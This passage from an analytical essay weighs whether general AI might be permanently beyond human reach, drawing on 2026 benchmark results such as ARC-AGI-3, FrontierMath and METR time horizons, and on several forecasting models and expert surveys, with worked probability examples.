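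Someone who accepts the measurements but still defends the barrier claim can probably best argue that the correlation fails somewhere below the human level, so bootstrapping stalls there. But people would still take part in the research. When AI tools do the checkable work with little human effort, researchers can spend nearly all their time on the rest and test far more of their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues also think that a narrow system could stumble on a broad advance, such as an algorithm that learns from very little data, while pursuing a better benchmark score. The barrier holds only if neither the researchers nor their tools would ever find the missing breakthrough, even by accident.

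## What the progress of AI systems shows so far

If general AI is too hard for people to build, AI systems should stop improving somewhere below the human level, and neither a different method nor more researchers, money and chips should restart progress. If it is only hard, researchers should often get stuck but eventually overcome each obstacle.

In 2010 the record of AI research did not settle whether building a general AI would be too hard even for augmented humans. Chalmers admitted that every path to AI had proved surprisingly difficult. He wrote that the pioneers of each method had made optimistic predictions, and disappointment had followed. I. J. Good, for example, had expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. Chalmers thought these failures should change people's beliefs significantly, but he found it hard to say what the lesson was.

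Since then, training large neural networks has progressed much further than the other methods. Much of the evidence on whether it is running into a barrier comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit co-founded by François Chollet. It consists of small turn-based computer games without instructions, so players have to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and says that people can solve all the games. Players also have to be efficient, and an AI counts as less efficient if it needs more actions on a level than the human baseline, which is the median among the people who completed that level.

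When the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark came out in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.5%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%.

These scores come from the foundation's standard harness, the software that controls a model's input, memory and tools. The foundation uses this harness for every company's models, and it lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The foundation also ran Astra with a harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. Astra scored 99.9% with that harness.

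The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that much of the press compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the figures come from different harnesses. The harness can matter more than how much the model reasons. With OpenAI's memory features and no reasoning, Astra scored 96.7%, far above its best result on the standard harness. On the standard harness, it scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off but only 17.5% with a little reasoning, which would be unexpected from a clean measure of ability.

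Low scores can also mislead. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and condense its history. The model had mainly lacked a working memory, so it would have been wrong to take the earlier failures as a sign of a deep limit.

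The 62.7% figure is better for comparing models. But the barrier claim is about what people can build, and people built the memory features too. People can therefore build a model and harness that together score 99.9%, regardless of how much each part contributes to the score.

ARC Prize had expected AI systems to remain less efficient than people, since even an AI that could finish a game might need far more exploration. But with OpenAI's memory features, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. The foundation stresses that the games are still a narrow test. Their rules never change and involve no chance, and each game has a definite goal. Few problems outside a game share these features.

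### Hard mathematics and long tasks

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI whose answers a computer can check. According to the technology outlet QbitAI, the best score was about 5% when the set came out in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that its new model scored 98%.

The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI published a corrected version of the benchmark in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. But the errors can't explain most of the rise. If 42% of the Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a model that scored 5% overall would still have solved only about 9% of the sound ones. Scores can also change after publication. The Next Web reports that the FrontierMath score OpenAI's launch post gave for Claude Fable 5.1, a rival model from Anthropic,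 changed from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%.

A more basic limitation is that every FrontierMath problem already has a definite answer. Mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking and which definitions to use, and the benchmark doesn't test either.

METR's time horizons measure how long a task an AI can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR timed people with relevant expertise on a range of tasks, then had AI models attempt the same ones. Models usually succeed at tasks that take people a few minutes and fail more often as the tasks get longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds on half its attempts. The model itself may take much less time.

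METR's estimates were about three and a half minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), about three and a half hours for GPT-5 (August 2025), and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). METR then ran short of tasks that were long enough, and warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was METR's next update, published in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Going from three and a half minutes with GPT-4 to 40 hours with Astra takes more than nine doublings, or about one every four and a half months over the three and a half years between the two models.

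This calculation is rough because METR has changed its tasks over time, and for the longest new ones it relies on estimates of how long people would take. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* collects other criticisms, starting with how unrealistic the tasks are. Most are software engineering tasks, and people who do well-defined programming tasks for a test work without the history, colleagues and changing requirements of a real job.

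None of these benchmarks is good enough to measure how far AI is from the human level. But they have different flaws, and all three show large gains, which would be surprising if AI systems had already stopped improving.

### What still fails

A 50% success rate is too low for most work. The time horizon at higher success rates depends on how mistakes arise. As a simple model, suppose that an AI has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute's worth of human work. If it succeeds half the time on tasks of length H, its chance of success on a task of length t is

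0.5^(t/H).

If H were 40 hours, the AI would complete 80% of tasks that take a person 13 hours, but would reach 99% only on tasks that take about 35 minutes. It would complete a task that takes a person a month (160 hours) about 6% of the time.

On this model, the length of task an AI can do depends on how often it makes fatal mistakes, and halving that rate doubles the length it can manage at any given success rate. We should therefore expect steadily improving systems to fail at month-long tasks, as today's do, until their error rate falls far enough. These failures would suggest a barrier if the error rate stopped falling.

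AI appears to be progressing more slowly in real workplaces than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google released about how their own staff use AI, and finds that the tasks it completes at these companies are much shorter than METR's chart suggests. At an 80% success rate, the length of task that AI could complete inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart had predicted. He attributes the gap partly to benchmark designers' need for tasks that a computer can mark, which tend to be unusually clear-cut.

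This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that simply extend the benchmark trend. It is much weaker evidence for a barrier, because the lengths that Naam reports were still growing, and four months is a short time to detect a plateau.

Progress in one ability evidently doesn't guarantee progress in others. The Next Web reports that in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, Astra did worse than its predecessor on customer support for banking, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. Its hallucination rate, a measure of how often a model makes up an answer, fell from 92% to 51% on one test of knowledge, which is still very high.

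The failures most relevant to the barrier claim involve judgement. METR's November update included open-ended tasks, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results. In one task, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and wasn't surprised that the models fell short.

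A plausible explanation for this weakness is the way developers train models. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. This method is much harder to use when success is vague or takes years to confirm, as with the choice of a research direction. Even how much AI helps research is hard for outsiders to judge. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

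### Whether general AI already exists

If Astra is a general AI, the barrier claim is already false. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, came close to saying that it is. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes him as predicting at the launch that people would look back and date the creation of AGI (artificial general intelligence) to about this time, and perhaps to this model. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of neural networks, disputed this within days, as the Spanish newspaper Expansión reported. ARC Prize called Astra a major milestone but does not claim that it is AGI, and had made clear when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score wouldn't prove it. (Astra is no longer OpenAI's newest model. ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking, included GPT-6.2 Astra by the end of November.)

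Part of the disagreement is over the definition of AGI. The foundation defines it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. OpenAI defines it as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. A high score on puzzle games does little to show whether a system meets OpenAI's definition. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) points out that OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, its own benchmark of economically valuable work.

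Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that the question has no answer until somebody specifies which tasks count, how often each comes up, how to score them and what resources the system may use. Generality is then an average over the chosen tasks:

G = Σ (share of task) × (performance on task).

Suppose an AI scores 95% on tasks with checkable answers and 40% on tasks that need judgement, while a typical professional scores 80% on both. If nine tenths of the tasks are checkable, the AI averages 89.5%, which is better than the professional. If half are checkable, it averages 67.5%, which is worse. The two are level when about 73% of the tasks are checkable. Two people who agree on every test result could therefore still disagree about whether the AI is general, because they have different mixes of tasks in mind.

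Majumdar also proves that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can make a system no longer count as general. But if generality is judged by an average of scores from 0 to 1, replacing 1% of the tasks changes that average by at most 0.01, so only a system very close to the threshold would lose its status. A system that was far better than people at every kind of task would stay general under any small change.

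People differ in what they can do, so comparing AI with humans doesn't settle which tasks matter. Most people couldn't design a test that METR would find useful, or solve a problem from FrontierMath. A system that matches the average person at everything is much easier to build than one that matches the best specialist in every field, which no single human does. When METR's staff reject tests that a model has designed, this shows that the model is worse than they are at designing tests, but it may still be better than the average person.

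In *Human ≠ AGI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that human intelligence is not fully general. He thinks a truly general system should be able to learn anything that any other system can learn, and humans fail that test. He imagines a company that announces a human-level AI which can't multiply 317 by 913. Its makers say the machine is working as intended, because most people can't do this in their heads. The AI researcher Yann LeCun gives another example of a human limit. If a surgeon cut a baby's optic nerve and reconnected its million or so fibres in a random order, the eye would deliver the same information, but the child would never learn to see properly, because human vision depends on neighbouring points staying close together.

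LeCun has concluded that there is no such thing as general intelligence, but he adds that there may be such a thing as human-level AI, so his conclusion does not rule out building AI that matches humans. Yampolskiy sets a far higher standard for general AI, equating it with superintelligence. A barrier to reaching that standard would be more likely but also less interesting, because people could build machines that match them at everything they do and still fall short of it.

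The barrier claim is about AI that performs at the human level in virtually all cognitive domains of interest. Astra probably doesn't meet that definition if the comparison is with competent specialists. It comes much closer if the comparison is with an average person, as in Chalmers's definition of AI, and the main reason for doubt is then its unreliability. Someone who defends the barrier claim has to choose a standard in advance, because otherwise they can dismiss any success by raising the standard.

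### Doubts about current methods

Many researchers think that today's methods will never produce a general AI. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* collected the published arguments in 2019. By "current methods" it means known techniques, without any qualitatively new ideas. Some of the arguments are about what the methods lack:

- Intelligence may depend on innate knowledge that developers can't feasibly write by hand, learn from data or recreate through artificial evolution.
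- Training may need more data than anyone can collect.
- The methods may be unable to produce particular abilities, such as understanding cause and effect, learning abstract rules, combining familiar concepts in new ways, applying lessons from one task to another, or using common sense.

Some of these arguments are weaker now than when they were made. The list included open-ended question-answering among the problems that researchers had long failed to solve, but language models now do it every day, though not always correctly. Astra's behaviour in ARC-AGI-3 is some evidence against the argument about abstract rules. Astra wrote down the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules and invented a shorthand for planning its moves. When it could run its own code in a maze with moving guards, it wrote programs to predict the patrols and checked the predictions against what happened.

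The argument about data is harder to assess. Astra learned new games with fewer actions than people need, but only after training on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. People are also born with the results of a long evolution, so it isn't obvious which comparison is fair.

AI Impacts also lists arguments from history, including one by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who compares AI with other hard problems. Albert Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and physicists first detected them 99 years later. For more than 60 years, people have predicted that controlled nuclear fusion is 40 years away. Brooks suspects that human-level AI is harder than either and will take hundreds of years. Few mainstream researchers are more pessimistic than Brooks, but he still predicts that people will succeed.

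In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, an academic society, more than three quarters of respondents thought today's methods were unlikely to lead to general AI. The figure comes from a New York Times article quoted in Slashdot's *Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Any Time Soon*. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, agreed that the technology wasn't sufficient. According to the article, he and many other scientists believe that general AI requires a new idea. The New York Times added that this idea could arrive tomorrow, but the industry would then need years to develop it.

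The respondents answered before any of the 2026 results, so some may have changed their minds, but in September 2026 LeCun still said, according to the French magazine Alliancy, that large language models were not a viable path to human-level intelligence. He has founded a company to pursue a different approach, in which AI learns how the physical world behaves, so he evidently doesn't rule out other approaches. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, is a sceptic only compared with people who expect general AI next year. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it was about a decade away.

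"This method won't get there" is a much weaker claim than "no method that humans can find will get there". In the nineteenth century, anyone who doubted that people would fly by flapping artificial wings was right, but it would have been a mistake to infer that they would never fly. The probability of a barrier is

P(current methods fail) × P(no other method works, given that they fail).

Someone might give current methods an even chance of failing, and think that if they do fail, there is a 20% chance that people will never find anything better. The probability of a barrier is then 10%. It would rise to 20% if sceptics persuaded this person that current methods are certain to fail. But most of the disagreement over the barrier claim is about whether people would find something better if current methods failed, and the survey result doesn't bear on that. Landgrebe and Smith are among the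 writers who argue that the chance of never finding anything better is high. They think that no mathematics can model the mind, and their argument doesn't depend on the shortcomings of any particular method.

### How much a run of successes proves

A barrier could lie just beyond the latest success, so no amount of progress short of a general AI can rule it out. Progress can still make it less likely. Imagine that the difficulty of the whole project runs from 0 to 100%, and that somebody starts by giving a barrier a 50% chance, with every position along the way equally likely. Once builders have covered a share x of the distance, the probability that a barrier still lies ahead is

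(1 − x) / (2 − x).

After 30% of the distance it is about 41%, and after 90% it is about 9%.

The calculation has two weak points. Nobody knows how much of the distance to a general AI developers have covered, since benchmark scores don't measure it. A rise in mathematics scores from 5% to 98% could be most of the way or a small part of it. Barriers may also be more likely near the end. If half of the probability of a barrier falls in the last 5% of the distance, then after developers have covered 90%, the chance that a barrier lies ahead is still about 34%.

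A long list of beaten benchmarks partly reflects where progress was easiest, because designers replace tests that AI systems master and prefer tasks that a computer can mark. But designers also often choose tasks because they expect them to be difficult for AI. ARC Prize looked for abilities that people have and machines lack, yet it took six months for a model's score to rise from almost nothing to 62.7%. Such failed predictions weaken any claim to know which ability will be the barrier.

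Progress also weakens one advantage of the barrier claim, which is that the limit on our ability to build minds could fall anywhere below the human level, so the claim needs no coincidence. As AI systems match people at more tasks, the range left for such a limit narrows. A defender now has to say that we can build systems that solve research-level mathematics and learn new games efficiently, but not systems with the remaining human abilities. That is increasingly like the view Chalmers found implausible, that our ability runs out at almost exactly the human level.

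The defender can avoid the coincidence by explaining why the limit should be there. The most promising explanation comes from the contrast between checkable tasks and judgement. Training requires a score, and perhaps nobody can devise a good enough one for some human abilities.

But people learn judgement from slow, sparse and often misleading feedback, so learning it doesn't require a perfect score. Developers can also pay experts to rate a model's decisions, or wait to see how its research turns out, though both are slower and more expensive than running a program. The explanation would be much more convincing if models made no progress on open-ended tasks despite years of serious effort with several methods. METR has only just added such tasks to its published update, so the record is still too short to show whether a lack of progress would last or models would just start improving later.

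## How forecasts treat a barrier that may never be passed

Anyone who forecasts when general AI will arrive has to give some probability, possibly zero, to its never arriving. Some forecasters state this probability. Others use methods that always produce a date, or estimate only when general AI will arrive if it does. Two forecasts with the same median year can therefore imply very different views of the barrier claim.

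### The first general AI as a bottleneck

In 1965 Good wrote that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make". Until such a machine exists, progress depends on what people can do with their tools. After that, machines can do the designing, and human ability no longer limits progress.

Chalmers quotes an extreme illustration that Yudkowsky published in 1996. Suppose designers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and AIs of human-level ability take over the job. Their first doubling takes two years. They then run on computers that are twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. The total is

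2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

although physical limits would end the process before speed became infinite. But the four years begin only when the first human-level AI exists. If people need 50 years to build it, everything takes 54 years, and if they can't build it, the process never starts. For anyone who expects this kind of acceleration, nearly all the uncertainty about later milestones is uncertainty about the first general AI.

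Many forecasters expect a less dramatic change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked how likely AI was to progress as much in two years as it did between 2018 and 2024. The median answer was 20% among experts on AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects. Estimates rose to 18% on the assumption that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, presumably among the superforecasters, since the experts were already at 20%. If so, the assumption more than doubled their estimate but still left such rapid progress unlikely.

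### The automated coder

AI systems could take over much of the design work before any of them is a general AI. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a mathematical model from a group that forecasts AI progress, divides the process into stages. The first ends with an "automated coder", an AI that can replace all the coders on a project to build general AI. The second ends with a "superhuman AI researcher", which also matches the best human at research taste. The human researchers become obsolete only at that point. A later milestone, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, comes closest to general AI as defined here.

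The AI Futures Project's model moves the bottleneck earlier. People have to build an automated coder with roughly the help they have today, and after that they have to supply only research taste. Someone who accepts the model's stages but still defends the barrier claim must say either that people will never build an automated coder or that they will get stuck even with one. The second is easier to believe, because an AI that speeds up AI research may not improve at everything else. The AI Futures Project says its modeling of the step from research ability to general ability is very rough.

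The model is poorly suited to finding a barrier. It predicts when the automated coder will arrive by extending the trend in METR's time horizons, adjusting for changes in the supply of chips and researchers and for the help that AI gives to research. It usually assumes that each doubling of the time horizon gets easier, on the reasoning that some AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, so the trend must eventually go to infinity. That reasoning fails if the barrier can never be passed. The model allows for slower growth in investment and chips, and in some simulations the intelligence explosion stalls until developers get more computing power.

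Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, adjusts the model's results for possible mistakes in it and for shortages of training data. These adjustments moved his median for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032. He gives it a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027 and a 90% chance of arriving by 2085. The 10% date is five years before his median, and the 90% date is more than 50 years after it. The remaining 10% must cover both arrival after 2085 and no arrival at all. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo thinks people should use such a detailed model only after they have considered simpler questions, including whether general AI is possible at all.

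Any method that extends a steadily growing trend has the same limitation, because the trend will eventually pass every target and so give a date even for impossible ones. For example, the AI Futures Project mentions a forecast based on the revenue of leading AI companies, which was about $20 billion a year and growing about 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The project points out that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off.

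### A problem of unknown difficulty

A forecaster who doesn't trust trends can instead start by assuming that nobody knows even roughly how hard a problem is. In an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt asked how to estimate the chance of solving such a problem. His examples include fusion power, the Goldbach conjecture in mathematics and superintelligence.

He supposes that a problem has a difficulty D, measured in resources. Spending less than D achieves nothing, and spending D solves the problem completely. To be very uncertain about D means, roughly, that no tenfold range has more than a 30% chance of containing it. Cotton-Barratt then suggests a simple approximation, in which D is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between a lowest plausible value x and a highest plausible value y. The chance of success by the time people have spent z is

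log(z/x) / log(y/x).

Every doubling of total effort between x and y therefore adds the same amount to the chance of success.

Suppose that general AI needs between 10⁶ and 10¹⁰ researcher-years and that people have already spent 10⁶. (These numbers are only an illustration.) The range covers four tenfold steps, so each has a 25% chance of containing D:

| Total effort (researcher-years) | Chance of success by then | Chance that the next tenfold increase succeeds, if nothing has worked yet |
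|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 0% | 25% |
| 10⁷ | 25% | 33% |
| 10⁸ | 50% | 50% |
| 10⁹ | 75% | 100% |

Growing the total effort tenfold gives a 25% chance of success, and growing it a further hundredfold, to 10⁹ researcher-years, raises the chance to 75%. If builders can never go beyond that total, the remaining 25% is the chance that general AI is out of reach.

How long this takes depends on how fast effort grows. A constant staff of 100,000 would need 90 years for the first tenfold increase and another 9,900 years for the hundredfold increase after it. If the staff grew by 4.3% a year, as American research effort has done, the tenfold increase would take about 37 years and the hundredfold increase a little over a century more. By then the project would employ about 42 million researchers. The chance of ever succeeding is the same in both cases if both reach 10⁹ researcher-years, but forecasts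 for 2100 would differ greatly.

The last column shows a weakness of the model. As failures accumulate, the probability of success with the next tenfold increase in researcher-years rises to 100%, because the model assumes that 10¹⁰ researcher-years will be enough. Such an upper limit makes sense if people know a slow method that would certainly work. Cotton-Barratt notes that the probability should then have a spike at the number of researcher-years that method would take. Re-running evolution would add such a spike if it were sure to succeed.

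Without a known method, he considers a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit. Benya Fallenstein and Alex Mennen had proposed it for the difficulty of building general AI. If people have spent z without success, the chance that they will still have failed after spending z′ is

(z/z′)^α,

where α sets how quickly the chance of failure shrinks. With α = 0.125, the first tenfold increase again has a 25% chance of success. But the next tenfold increase has a 25% chance of success if the first one fails, and so does every later one. After a thousandfold increase, the total chance of success is about 58%, compared with 75% in the table.

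This is more cautious, but it still implies that unlimited effort would eventually succeed. Cotton-Barratt objects that some problems will turn out to be impossible. A forecaster who wants to include that possibility has to set aside some probability for it separately. The barrier claim is slightly different, because it requires only that D is greater than any effort people will ever manage. But it affects the forecast in the same way, by leaving some probability that success never comes.

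### What failure and partial success add

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 10% chance that there is a barrier. If there isn't one, the forecaster expects success to arrive gradually, and by now it should have arrived with a probability of one half. Nobody has succeeded. Failure was certain if there is a barrier and had a 50% chance if there isn't, so by Bayes' theorem the chance of a barrier is now

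0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 18%.

By the time 90% of the expected successes should have come, continued failure would raise it to about 53%.

The sooner a forecaster expected success, the more that failure so far should raise their probability that general AI is impossible. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, calculated the effect of 64 years of failure, counting from the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that founded the field of AI. He started with a 20% chance that general AI is impossible. For someone who thought in 1956 that the first year of research had a 1 in 300 chance of succeeding, the 20% rises only to 23%. With a 1 in 100 chance it rises to 29%, and with a 1 in 10 chance to 67%.

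Broken promises about AI are therefore strong evidence of a barrier only for people who believed them. Someone who expected the work to take centuries should hardly be surprised that it wasn't finished by 2020. Davidson thinks the update to 67% is implausibly large, and takes this as a reason not to have started out so optimistic.

These calculations use only the fact that nobody has built a general AI. They leave out what AI systems have learned to do, which is evidence against a barrier. Suppose the forecaster at 18% judges that recent progress was three times as likely without a barrier as with one. The odds of a barrier then fall from 2:9 to 2:27, or about 7%, which is less than the original 10%. Nobody knows the right factor, but any factor above two would more than cancel the effect of the failure to build a general AI so far.

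Partial success is weaker evidence that general AI can be built if the remaining part is unlike what people have already done. Cotton-Barratt warns that one sub-question may account for almost all of a problem's difficulty, so answering the others hardly helps. Davidson extends his model by supposing that general AI requires several independent achievements. Forecasters would then learn nothing about the third from seeing the first two solved quickly. He calls full independence fairly unrealistic, and it probably is, since the same training methods have improved AI at language, mathematics and games. But the barrier claim will remain plausible after much more progress only if something like independence holds.

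Assuming that general AI requires many achievements can make a forecast more optimistic. When Davidson increased the number of required achievements from one to 100 and held the chance of success in the first 100 years constant, the chance of general AI by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 6.9%. Success in the early years is much less likely when every achievement is required, so more of the probability falls in later decades. He made no assumption about how many achievements were still missing in 2020.

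Other forecasters have reached very low figures by multiplying the chances of many required steps. An entry in a 2023 Open Philanthropy essay contest estimated the chance of each step given the earlier ones, with estimates from 16% to 95%, and put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 at 0.4%. Multiplication can make even moderate doubts look overwhelming, since ten steps with a 60% chance each give a combined chance of 0.6%. The entry attributed many of its doubts to the short deadline, so its result is a forecast of delay rather than of a permanent barrier.

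### Davidson's outside view

Davidson mainly aimed to find a reasonable starting forecast for someone isolated since 1956. Each year this person hears how much research and computing power has gone into AI, and that nobody has built a general AI yet, but nothing about what AI systems can do.

The simplest approach is Laplace's rule of succession. After N years of failure, it puts the chance of success in the next year at 1/(N + 2). With N = 64 this is 1/66, and the chance of success by 2036 is 20%. However, Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains that the same rule would have given the people at Dartmouth a 50% chance of succeeding in the first year and a 91% chance within ten.

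Davidson replaced the initial 50% with a much lower figure, estimated from the history of other ambitious technologies and of mathematical conjectures. He thought anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 was reasonable for the first year. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the chance in the next year after 64 failed years is 1/(300 + 64), and the chance of general AI by 2036 is about 4%. Measuring effort in researcher-years instead raises this to 8%, and using computing power raises it to 15%, because both were growing quickly.

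His central estimate combined these methods, with an initial weight of 10% on general AI being impossible. It gave an 8% chance of general AI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100, so the median date is later than 2100. The weight on impossibility, slightly increased by the years of failure, explains only a small part of the remaining 80%. The rest is the chance that people build general AI after 2100. His most pessimistic version doubles the weight on impossibility and gives only a 5% chance by 2100, mainly because it also assumes a much lower chance of success each year.

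A LessWrong commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the framework useless, arguing that AI research had no clear-cut first trial, let alone one with a sensible probability that could tell us about later trials. This is a fair complaint about realism, because nobody could have built a general AI in 1956. Davidson replies to similar criticism that the trials needn't be real events, since they only serve to generate a reasonable distribution over the total effort required. But the result depends largely on the first-trial probability, and he admits that choosing it is very subjective.

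The forecast also deliberately leaves out what researchers have learned about AI since 1956. Davidson wanted people to adjust it for what AI can do, and without that adjustment its 8% chance isn't a sensible final estimate in 2026.

### Cotra's tail and Metaculus

Cotra's 2020 report explicitly described how people might build transformative AI and estimated a median date of 2050. The most demanding of its six hypotheses was the evolution anchor. Cotra gave the six a combined weight of 90% and left 10% for the possibility that none was right. In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, summarised the result as about an 80% chance of transformative AI by 2100.

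The remaining fifth is not an estimate of the chance of a barrier, because it includes cases where the computing power needed for training is unaffordable in 2100 but affordable in 2200, and cases where computing power isn't the main obstacle. Cotra was asking when training would become affordable, so she had no need to separate these cases.

Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts, collects probability distributions over dates. In July 2026 its median date for the first general AI system was October 2032, based on about 1,900 forecasters. Any probability that a forecaster puts beyond the end of the date scale could reflect either a barrier that is never passed or a very late arrival. A correct forecast of "never" is also hard to reward, because no one can confirm it while general AI could still arrive. Forecasters therefore have less reason to think carefully about that part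 of the distribution than about the next ten years.

### "Never" in expert surveys

A survey can offer "never" as an answer. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reissued the results of a survey that Müller and Bostrom carried out in 2012 and 2013. They asked experts by what year high-level machine intelligence, meaning AI that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The typical expert gave it a 50% chance by some time between 2040 and 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

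In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 170 experts estimated when the chance of general AI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Two ticked "never" for 10%, seven for 50% and 28 for 90%. Ticking "never" for 90% means giving at least a 10% chance that general AI will never arrive, which is weaker than calling it impossible. About one expert in six held that view, while about one in 25 thought it at least as likely as not that general AI would never arrive. Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out when they calculated the typical dates, so each date comes only from people who thought the stated probability would eventually be reached. They also told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which excludes events such as a world war.

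AI Impacts' most recent large survey, conducted in 2023, asked thousands of AI researchers when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. The survey also asked when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and those answers gave a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date should not be later than the first. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the difference to the time needed for economic deployment, but the question was about what machines could do, not whether employers would use them. It seems more likely that many respondents hadn't thought the questions through.

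Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the data and found that the form of the question mattered too. Half of the researchers gave the number of years until each event was 10%, 50% or 90% likely, and the others gave its probability within a fixed number of years. Those who gave probabilities were consistently more cautious. The median researcher in that group gave a 10% chance of full automation of occupations within 50 years, while the median in the other group was a 50% chance within 70 years.

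Forecasters who must answer with a number of years have no easy way to say "never". When researchers were asked how many years it would take for full automation of occupations to become 90% likely, the median answer was 100 years, but the average was about a million. Some people evidently entered enormous numbers, perhaps because they had no better way to say they didn't expect it at all.

How much sceptics affect a forecast depends on how analysts combine the answers. AI Impacts fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers and then averaged the probabilities. Gamma distributions always rise to 100% eventually, so they can represent a permanent barrier only as a very long delay. Averaging still gives the sceptics some weight, but taking the median may not. If eight experts are certain of success by 2100 and two are certain of failure, the average chance is 80%, but the median is 100%.

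In the real data, experts were sharply divided over whether all occupations would be automated by 2100, with many giving probabilities near zero and many near one. Averaging their forecasts pushed the date by which full automation was 80% likely back to 2843. Adamczewski preferred the median, though with very low confidence that it was better, and combined both questions to get a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. But a quarter of the experts gave no more than a 25% chance even by 2103. It is unclear from the survey whether they believe in a barrier or just expect a long wait.

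### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) separates the two questions more clearly. In April and May 2026, the institute asked a panel of AI experts how likely general AI was before 2100 and, if it did arrive by then, when. The median expert gave an 80% chance. If it arrives before 2100, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median date of 2047.

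It would be a mistake to report this as an even chance of general AI by 2050. The 50% applies only within the 80% of cases in which it arrives this century, so the overall chance is about

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%.

Similarly, the overall probability is about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. The overall median is the year when the conditional probability reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. This is halfway between the conditional probabilities of 50% for 2050 and 75% for 2065, so if the probability rises evenly between those years, the median is about 2057.

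A considerable chance of failure moves the median by only about seven years. If the chance that general AI doesn't arrive this century were 10%, the same calculation would give a median of about 2053. If it were above 50%, the median would not fall before 2100. A median year is therefore a poor guide to what a forecaster thinks about the barrier claim, especially one who considers a barrier unlikely but possible.

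Multiplying the panel's medians gives only an approximation, because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. In a panel of three, for example, the first expert might give general AI a 90% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it comes by then, a 90% chance of coming by 2050. The second might give 80% and 20%, and the third 30% and 50%. Multiplying the medians gives 80% × 50% = 40%, but the experts' own probabilities of general AI by 2050 are 81%, 16% and 15%, with a median of 16%.

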